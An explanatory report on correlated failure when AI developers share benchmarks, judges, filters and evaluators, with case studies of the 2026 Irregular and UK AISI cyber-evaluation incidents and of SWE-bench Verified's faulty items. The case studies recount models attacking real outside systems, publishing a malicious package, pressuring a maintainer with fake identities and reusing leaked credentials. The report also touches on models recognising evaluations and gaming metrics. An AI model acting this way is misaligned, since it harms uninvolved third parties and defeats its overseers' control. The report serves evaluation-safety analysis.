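# Shared failure risk when AI systems must use the same evaluations and safety tools

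## How a shared test or safety tool can make failures coincide

AI developers test their models before release and use software to catch harmful requests and answers once a model is in use. Companies share most of these tests and tools. Developers publish scores on the same public tests, and several hire the same outside firms to attack their systems. Governments have begun to make such practices mandatory. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement that calls for independent evaluation.

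A shared component is a test, judge model, environment, filter, scanner or auditor on which several AI systems rely.

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which many developers report scores |
| Judge model | A language model that grades, monitors or filters another model's output | A model that reads thousands of chatbot answers and marks each one harmful or harmless |
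| Evaluation environment | The computers, network and scenario in which testers run a model | An isolated network of dummy servers that an AI agent tries to break into |
| Filter | Software that blocks certain requests or answers while a system is in use | A classifier that stops questions about making nerve agents |
| Scanner | Software that searches code or files for known weaknesses | Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software packages against lists of known vulnerabilities |
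| Auditor, or evaluator | An organisation that tests or audits an AI system, inside or outside the developer | Irregular, an outside firm that has run security tests for AI developers |

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying fault makes several systems fail at once. Correlated errors is a looser term for errors that coincide more often than they would if each system failed independently. Both are the usual concerns about a monoculture, a term computer scientists took from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole region's crop if every field holds the same plant. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the term to include similar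 systems, such as two products trained on the same data. The wider sense is more useful for safety tools because two filters with different brand names can share most of their components.

### Who makes everyone use the same tool

A monoculture can form without a law requiring it. Bommasani and colleagues cite company figures showing that HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, had 700 corporate customers in 2021, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same drift in British finance, where each firm makes a reasonable choice of a leading model supplier, but no firm can see the shared dependency from its own position. In the Irregular incidents of 2026, several AI developers had also chosen the same testing firm without any statute requiring it.

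Laws can also lead developers to use the same tests and safety tools, with varying force. The most direct kind of statute requires a specific tool, such as a particular test suite or filter. A statute can instead refer to a standard, a written method that several tools may follow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a mild case of the second kind. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they incorporate national and international standards. That duty doesn't require them to use any particular test. Even if a law required developers to follow a standard, they could still choose among competing vendors' tools. But if the standard omitted something, all of those tools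 might omit it too.

The most loosely worded rules require tests that reflect the "state of the art", as the EU AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models. Such rules don't name a product, but a developer that may have to defend its choice to a regulator has an obvious motive to choose what its competitors chose.

A mandate is a legal or contractual duty to use a given tool, method, standard or class of evaluator. It reaches more firms than market concentration alone, because it also binds those that would have chosen something else. It also makes backups less useful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that most application developers keep a working backup with a second model provider, so that one provider's failure would not take down every application at once. A backup is little help if only the prescribed tool satisfies the law.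 A mandate also slows replacement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a statute names a particular scanner, a company that finds a flaw in it cannot switch to another until legislators amend the statute.

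### Four routes from one fault to many failures

Bengio and colleagues describe "single points of failure" in AI. Many applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields depend on a small number of general-purpose models, mostly from the United States and China, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it. Because the applications are so varied, neither developers nor regulators can easily track which ones depend on a given model. Repairing a model after deployment also disrupts whatever is already running on it. The argument is about models that power products, but it applies directly to judge models and to any filter that runs on a language model. It applies to benchmarks and auditors by analogy.

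The hardest way to notice that a shared tool can make failures coincide is through a blind spot. If the tool cannot detect some class of defect, every system with that defect passes, and nothing looks wrong at the time. Using more tools does not necessarily help, because they can have the same blind spot. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Only 5 of the 40 ran the agent in containers or against live systems; 34 used a sandbox, a simplified and sealed-off setting. In 26, the agent had only constrained tools, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that lacked the means to do harm. A developer could get good scores on twenty of these benchmarks and learn very little about how the agent behaves with broad permissions on a production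 network.

Agreement between tools can even mislead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents with the same base model can all fail on the same input, and that their consensus then looks like reliability. Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what the systems share. Models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often than their separate error rates would predict. For models built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), the results were mixed, which surprised the researchers, and varied with the method of adaptation. A shared component is therefore a reason to suspect that failures will coincide, but not proof that they will.

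An outage of a shared component is much easier to notice. When the component stops, so does everything that cannot run or ship without it. The severity depends on a design choice that users rarely see. A filter that fails closed blocks all traffic and stops every service behind it, while one that fails open lets those services keep running unfiltered. An outage can also be planned. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions that retiring a widely used model may change the risk profile of many businesses at once. Retiring a judge model would also make old test results hard to compare with new ones.

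In a common compromise, an attacker has to take over the shared component, or learn to defeat it, only once to gain a way past every system that trusts it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that the targets need not use an identical tool. It cites experiments with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model misjudge them. Examples designed against one model also defeated other models to the extent that the models shared structure, and in the extreme case the second model got every example wrong.

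The last route is a common target, where a component that may work well at release gets worse because everyone uses it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Gaming one metric raises that score a lot and leaves the others unchanged, whereas real improvement raises every score a little. Gaming is therefore the most effective strategy when there is only one metric, though they note that a player can still pick one of several metrics and game it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

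None of this requires bad intent. Public test questions end up in training data, which makes scores on fixed tests hard to interpret, as *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to studies of a newer problem, in which AI systems may alter their behaviour once they recognise an evaluation. If every developer uses the same evaluation environment, their systems could all recognise it from the same clues.

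### Why developers and regulators share anyway

The arguments for common tools are strong, and comparability may be the strongest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that results for AI agents may depend substantially on how testers configure the system and set up the test. Two developers using private methods can therefore both report "low risk" and mean different things. Bengio and colleagues list limited standardisation among the open problems of AI risk management because it complicates both compliance and assessment. A regulator who wants to know which of five models is the most dangerous needs results for all five from the same test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* presents a public dashboard that sorts benchmark results by category of systemic risk and lets readers change how the scores combine. Such a dashboard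 could hardly exist without shared tests.

Sharing a test also saves money and can improve its quality. Machine learning has long relied on shared resources. Bommasani and colleagues mention ImageNet, a labelled collection of images that has supported thousands of researchers, and BERT, a language model whose release improved results across the whole field. Building a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons takes biologists, security clearances and months of work. A small developer working alone would probably write a bad test or none at all. A shared test improves the weakest testing, which is probably where many of the worst failures occur.

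Easier repair is the benefit of a shared tool that people most often forget. A fault in the tool reaches everyone, but so does the fix, whereas ten private tools with the same fault need ten separate discoveries and patches. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about detection. When one algorithm determines all outcomes, a bias in them can be traced to that algorithm, but when many algorithms are involved, the outcomes depend on a complicated mix of rankings and timing, and no single cause stands out.

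Together, these arguments suggest that sharing a test or safety tool improves results on ordinary days but risks larger failures on bad ones. The surprising claim in the 2021 paper is that sharing can also make results worse on ordinary days.

### A more accurate tool, a worse total

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Neither firm knows the candidates' true worth, so each ranks them using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the total worth of the people hired.

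Under the theorem's two conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves each firm better off using it, whatever its rival does. Yet both firms would do better if they both used their own human evaluators than if they both used this algorithm.

The reason lies with the firm that hires second. Suppose for a moment that the algorithm and the humans are equally accurate. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the number two on the common list. If it has a list of its own, two things can happen. Either the lists agree on the best candidate, who is gone, and the second firm takes its own number two, which is on average no better or worse than the other number two. Or the lists disagree, and the second firm gets its own number one. Write π₁ and π₂ for the worth of the first and second names on the firm's own list and σ₁ for the first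 name on the rival's. The average gain from independence is then

E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where the last factor equals 1 if the lists disagree at the top and 0 if they agree. The first condition of the theorem says that this gain is positive.

As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point at which a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But the rival, being accurate, tends to take the better candidates first. The firm would find better candidates left over if its rival used a human evaluator, which is the second condition. Both firms are therefore worse off using the algorithm than they would be if it didn't exist, yet if it is slightly more accurate still, both will adopt it. The paper compares this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, where a new road can slow everyone down because each driver sensibly takes it.

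The loss is small in the paper's examples. With three candidates, uniformly distributed worth and Gaussian noise, a common list can lower welfare by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets roughly 0.551 instead of 0.552. Some kinds of noise produce no loss, and with others a common list can be better than an independent one of equal accuracy.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set an upper limit on the damage (this is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 author is Jon). For any number of firms and information sources, the best achievable welfare is at most twice the welfare that results when every firm pursues its own interest. They call this result reassuring. But the proof assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A systematic blind spot in a safety tool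 violates this assumption, and if sources violate it badly enough, the limit disappears.

The limit on how much worse monoculture can be also depends on freedom of choice. It holds because a firm that would gain from independent information can seek it out. Hedden and Raghavan contrast this with a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which every firm has to use the common ranking, and monoculture can be arbitrarily worse than a mix of different algorithms. A legal mandate looks much more like Peng and Garg's model.

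The hiring result applies only partly to AI testing. Firms in the model compete for the same people, whereas one developer's safety test does not become less useful because a rival's test was good. The point about information does apply. Consulting the same list twice adds nothing, but a second independent list can add information even if it is somewhat worse.

### Ten systems with the same defect

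We can calculate how many of ten AI systems with the same dangerous defect would get through testing.

In arrangement (a), all ten developers use the same tool, which has a 2% chance of missing this kind of defect. Because the defect is the same in every system, the tool catches it in all ten or in none. In arrangement (b), each developer uses its own tool, and each tool independently has a 5% chance of missing the defect. In arrangement (c), every system must pass two independent tools, each with a 5% chance of missing the defect.

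| Arrangement | At least one system passes | All ten pass | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One shared tool, 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.2 |
| (b) Ten separate tools, 5% each | about 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| (c) Two tools on every system, 5% each | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.025 |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰. It comes partly from the weaker tools and partly from having ten chances for a miss instead of one. Even with a 2% miss rate, ten independent tools would let at least one system through about 18% of the time. The 0.25% is 0.05 × 0.05.

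Whether (a) or (b) is preferable depends on the harm. If the defect is a willingness to help someone build a pathogen, one system that escapes detection may be enough to cause the harm, and (b) is the worst of the three arrangements. If the danger is that every hospital loses its software on the same afternoon, (b) carries almost no risk, unlike (a).

Arrangement (b) has diversity across systems because different developers use different checks, but each system gets only one. Arrangement (c) has diversity within the checks on each system. Although each tool in (c) is worse than the shared tool in (a), (c) is less likely than (a) to let any system through, and less likely to let all ten through at once. It is also far less likely than (b) to let any system through, though (b) is less likely to let through all ten. A diversity requirement, meaning a rule that two or more tools, methods or suppliers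 must differ in a stated way, should specify which kind of diversity it requires. "Developers should use a variety of tools" could describe either (b) or (c), yet (b) is 160 times as likely to let at least one system through.

Hedden and Raghavan found a milder version of the same pattern in simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates. A shared algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The averaging algorithm used all the available information in every decision. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would pay to build it, because someone has to develop each of the underlying estimates.

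Arrangement (c) needs twenty test runs where the others need ten. It also produces more false alarms, because a system is held back if either tool flags it. With a 5% false alarm rate per tool, nearly 10% of sound systems would be stopped. Nor does it protect against outages. If both tools have to work before anything can ship, an outage in either one would halt all ten developers at once.

All the figures for (b) and (c) assume independence, which real arrangements are unlikely to achieve fully. Suppose the second tool in (c) misses 40% of the defects that got past the first, instead of 5%. The joint miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, which is no improvement over the single shared tool in (a). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure, still leave a 10% chance of total failure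 if they all fail together. The paper concludes that research should often favour a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often.

Hedden and Raghavan call the assumption of independent errors implausible for both people and algorithms. Hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates, and separately built algorithms learn from overlapping data. Evaluators therefore can't assume that two safety tools fail independently just because they come from different vendors. They can test this by planting known defects, seeing which ones the first tool misses, and counting how many of those the second tool catches.

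## One testing firm and four AI developers: the Irregular incidents of 2026

Irregular is a security startup with offices in Israel and the United States. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that leading AI developers rely on it to evaluate their newest models. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems. No law required the four developers to use Irregular, but a fault in its test environment affected all of them.

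The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, the tester gives the model a fictional scenario and hides secret information, the "flag", on another machine in the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. Developers switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking to find out what the underlying model can do, which is safe only if the environment is properly sealed.

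According to Irregular's postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, on both the new model and an older one for comparison, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Nobody can read that many logs in three days. Software doesn't help much, because most monitoring tools flag hacking, which the models have been asked to do.

### A fictional company with a real company's name

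The postmortem describes in detail one scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such a name does not belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website whose domain matched the name.

Irregular gave the models the name and internal network addresses of the simulated target. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain instead. Anthropic's account suggests that its model did this because it had trouble reaching the simulated target and then discovered that a company of the same name was reachable over the internet.

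Anthropic had stated in its prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it. The false statement itself did some harm, because a model told it is offline has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

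These incidents would have been easy to prevent. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures".

### What the four developers disclosed

Anthropic published first, on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six runs, in three incidents, that ended in unauthorised access to three organisations. Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the matching name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into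 one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

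OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed an incident the same week, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google was the last to confirm one, saying in September that a Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

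Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count is consistent with that, at about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, although some of those runs may not have used Irregular's environments. Even a rate this low can make an incident likely when a supplier runs thousands of simulations for each of several clients. Suppose the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and each of four developers had 5,000 independent runs. Any one developer would have a 39% chance of at least one break-in, and there would be an 86% chance that at least one of the four had one. The rate also counts only runs in which a model attacked something real, and leaves out those in which the connection was just as open but the model happened not to use it.

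### Was it one issue?

Irregular says that all the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue, and that this issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Its spokesperson told Martin that the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Constantin reports that, after Google's confirmation, Irregular said the same of all four companies.

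The claim of a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic states that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one had the matching name. The PyPI incident began when the model found a made-up company's setup instructions, which listed a nonexistent package for employees to install. The model created a package under that name. In the third incident, the model could not reach its assigned target and looked for others.

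On a charitable reading, the single scenario could cover OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Opus 4.7 runs, and leave out the rest of what Anthropic reported. Irregular's sentence is about disclosures that came after Anthropic's, and its postmortem concentrates on the matching name, which also appears in OpenAI's account. But Google's three systems are a slightly awkward fit, since Irregular mentions only one real domain and one other site with a somewhat similar name, though the three systems may belong to one company. The January incident doesn't obviously fit either. Anthropic says the same partner built all four evaluations, so the January evaluation was Irregular's too, but Anthropic describes a model that broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

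Several scenarios shared one kind of fault, which was the common cause: the models had an internet connection after being told they had none. The fictional company's matching name appeared in only one scenario, where it gave different developers' models the same victim. Renaming the company would not have prevented the PyPI upload. Irregular did not explain in its postmortem whether a single faulty setting had spread across scenarios or its staff had repeated the same mistake.

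Irregular also argues that the matching-name incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. Constantin similarly treats the affair as a problem of managing a supplier. Anthropic initially leaned the same way, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend, but it changed its mind in September. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults the models themselves for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

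These explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But different models behaved differently with the same open connection, so the damage from a shared fault depended partly on which model was exposed to it.

### How one discovery reached the other developers

The fault had existed since January at the latest, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusions. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to check its own records, which led to the discovery of the fault.

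Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Although Constantin's headline has Irregular informing all four developers in late July, it was Anthropic that informed Irregular.

Sharing a testing firm exposed four developers to one supplier's mistake, but it also allowed one developer's discovery to reach another within a week. If each developer had hired a different firm, and each firm had made its own mistake, the others would have had a reason to look for problems after Anthropic's finding but would not have known where to look. Irregular, by contrast, knew which of its clients had used the environment.

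This advantage has limits. Four large developers used Irregular's tests for months, but this did not necessarily provide four separate inspections, because each developer may have relied on the supplier to have checked. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. In its large security drive that spring, it had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

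The warning also reached clients much sooner than the public. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other customers had been affected, and Google's confirmation came six weeks later. Irregular says it timed its postmortem to follow its customers' own statements. This is understandable for a firm under contract to competitors, but it meant that outsiders had to work out the extent of the shared fault from successive announcements.

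SC Media's October commentary, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, proposes that if an evaluator discovers months later that it configured a test wrongly, it should be able to tell each customer whether that customer's runs used the faulty configuration. The commentary compares this to ordinary software operations, where engineers expect to be able to check which version was running on a given day and who approved it. Anthropic's late discovery of the January incident is a good argument for such records, because the company had searched for affected runs in good faith and still missed one.

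The shared fault also interrupted testing. Irregular paused the evaluations involved, and Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until new rules were in place.

### A different evaluator in the same month

Having more evaluators might limit the damage from a mistake like Irregular's, which may have been so harmful because four developers relied on the firm. A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, helps assess that remedy because it happened in an environment unrelated to Irregular. AISI receives access to models under voluntary agreements rather than a legal mandate, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

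AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times in a comparison of two simulated networks, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

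| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose, so that models could download tools |
| Instructions about the internet | Prompts denied that there was any | No rules on how models could use it |
| Developers' cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| How the problem came to light | Searches of old transcripts, up to seven months later | A security alert about unusual traffic, within three days |
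| Affected runs | Fewer than 1 in 10,000, by Irregular's estimate | 10 of 122 |

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's figure comes from one difficult exercise and Irregular's from many simulations. Still, AISI had not told its models that they were offline, so a false claim about internet access, as in the Irregular incidents, cannot be the only thing that leads a model to attack outsiders.

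The similarities between the Irregular and AISI incidents are more important. Both testers had removed the developers' safeguards, left the rules about internet access unclear or wrong, and lacked monitoring that could stop a run in progress. Both had also, at least sometimes, set a task that the model could not complete as intended. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt suggested to the model that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI says that its choices about internet access and classifiers were common practice among evaluators. These shared habits were enough to produce similar failures within months of each other, even though Irregular and AISI did not share an environment.

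The model was another common factor, and a second or third evaluator would have been testing the same one. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's 122 runs and for nine of the ten that went wrong. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

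With more evaluators, Irregular's mistake would have reached fewer developers. But each additional firm would have added another environment that someone could misconfigure, as with the ten separate tools in the earlier calculation. A warning might not have spread, either. AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, two days after Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations, and ran until AISI's security team noticed the traffic on 28 July.

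As far as anyone knows, the failure wasn't universal. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking third parties in its own evaluations. This is only moderate evidence, because Anthropic's first scan had missed an incident.

AISI's case also shows how one model's behaviour can affect another's test when one evaluator tests several developers' models on the same task with an open connection. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

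### Repairs, and a new common rulebook

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and promised to check fictional names again before each run, since somebody can register a matching domain at any time. An unnamed person told Semafor that Irregular has also cut off internet access for all the models it tests. AISI initially planned live monitoring and finer controls on internet access. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access. Irregular and AISI both argue, however, that a hacking test without internet access is less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

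Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI agreed to take part. The paper does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

Anthropic set out the most detailed new rules on 31 August. They apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also confirm that the task can be solved, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope. Prompts should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment is faulty and a claim about it turns out to be false, as happened at Irregular.

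Anthropic later described these as requirements for its partners, which makes them a contractual mandate, and a fairly sensible one. Evaluators can still build their own environments, so a single wrong setting is less likely to affect them all. But they all work from the same checklist and so share its gaps, and monitoring could be one of them. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on these incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they judged from that reasoning that the internet was simulated.

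Government guidance followed on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies advise operators to assume that AI agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies want models confined to a strict list of approved network connections, and that they ask organisations to report incidents and near-misses to government centres. Reporting is voluntary, but if evaluators did report, a warning could pass between firms that have no supplier in common. The industry would then get the main benefit that sharing brought in July without all depending on the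 same test environment.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that this leaves out the outsiders whose systems the models entered. He has a commercial interest in the issue because he sells security services, but he is right about the omission. The company whose name Irregular happened to choose had no part in any testing contract and could not have protected itself by choosing a different evaluator.

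METR is conducting the independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It allows METR to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR staff also received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerned the use of AI to speed up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation of the hacking incidents is separate. METR does not appear to have published the findings of that investigation by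 December.

AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. Two evaluators with separate environments would then depend on the same nonprofit to explain what went wrong. METR would be in a good position to find a cause common to both incidents, but anything it overlooked could be missing from both explanations.

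## A common test with hidden faults: SWE-bench

In the Irregular incidents, a fault in a shared test environment let models attack real companies. A fault in a shared test's questions is harder to notice, because the test still runs and produces a score. SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming, had such faults for years, and OpenAI relied on one version of it when rating how risky its models were.

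### How a software repair becomes a test item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from fixes that programmers made to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each item combines a bug report, a programmer's fix and the tests that came with the fix. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the bug is gone. The other set passed both before and after, so it checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if its fix passes both sets.

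This method supplies thousands of realistic items with ready-made answer keys. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other solutions. In one item from the scikit-learn project, the tests require a warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot read.

OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove faulty items. A group of 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 items, with three developers checking each one. OpenAI dropped any item in which even one reviewer saw a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, consists of 500 of the remaining items. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on Verified. An easier mix of items may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, so the faulty items had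 made the model look less capable than it was.

### Evidence about autonomy

OpenAI wanted a better version of SWE-bench partly for safety reasons. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, then had a category called Model Autonomy. The ability to do software engineering unaided was a key component of that category's Medium risk level.

In January 2025, o3-mini became OpenAI's first model to reach that level. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card, a published report on its safety testing, that its performance on SWE-bench Verified "elevates it to Medium". The model solved 61% of the items with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with a public set. The framework barred release only at High or above, so the rating did not block o3-mini's release, but OpenAI gave the model's Medium ratings as one reason for strengthening safeguards.

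OpenAI has since revised the framework, and its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists AI Self-improvement among the tracked categories and no longer lists Model Autonomy. But when OpenAI published an audit of the test in February 2026, it still described tracking software-engineering ability as an important part of the framework.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 items were extremely difficult or impossible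 to solve, even for the best model or a human, because of faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that required details a correct fix does not need. In an item from the pylint project, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The item's description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One item comes from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

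The 59.4% applies only to the audited items, which OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, had trouble with them. That is 82 items, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share of faulty items may well be higher, because items that o3 solved reliably can have the opposite fault: tests too weak to reject a bad fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents an automated method that strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 items, after which scores fell.

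OpenAI also looked for leaked items. Developers train models on popular public code like these projects, so a model's training data may include the original fix. OpenAI first saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description does not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model identified roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

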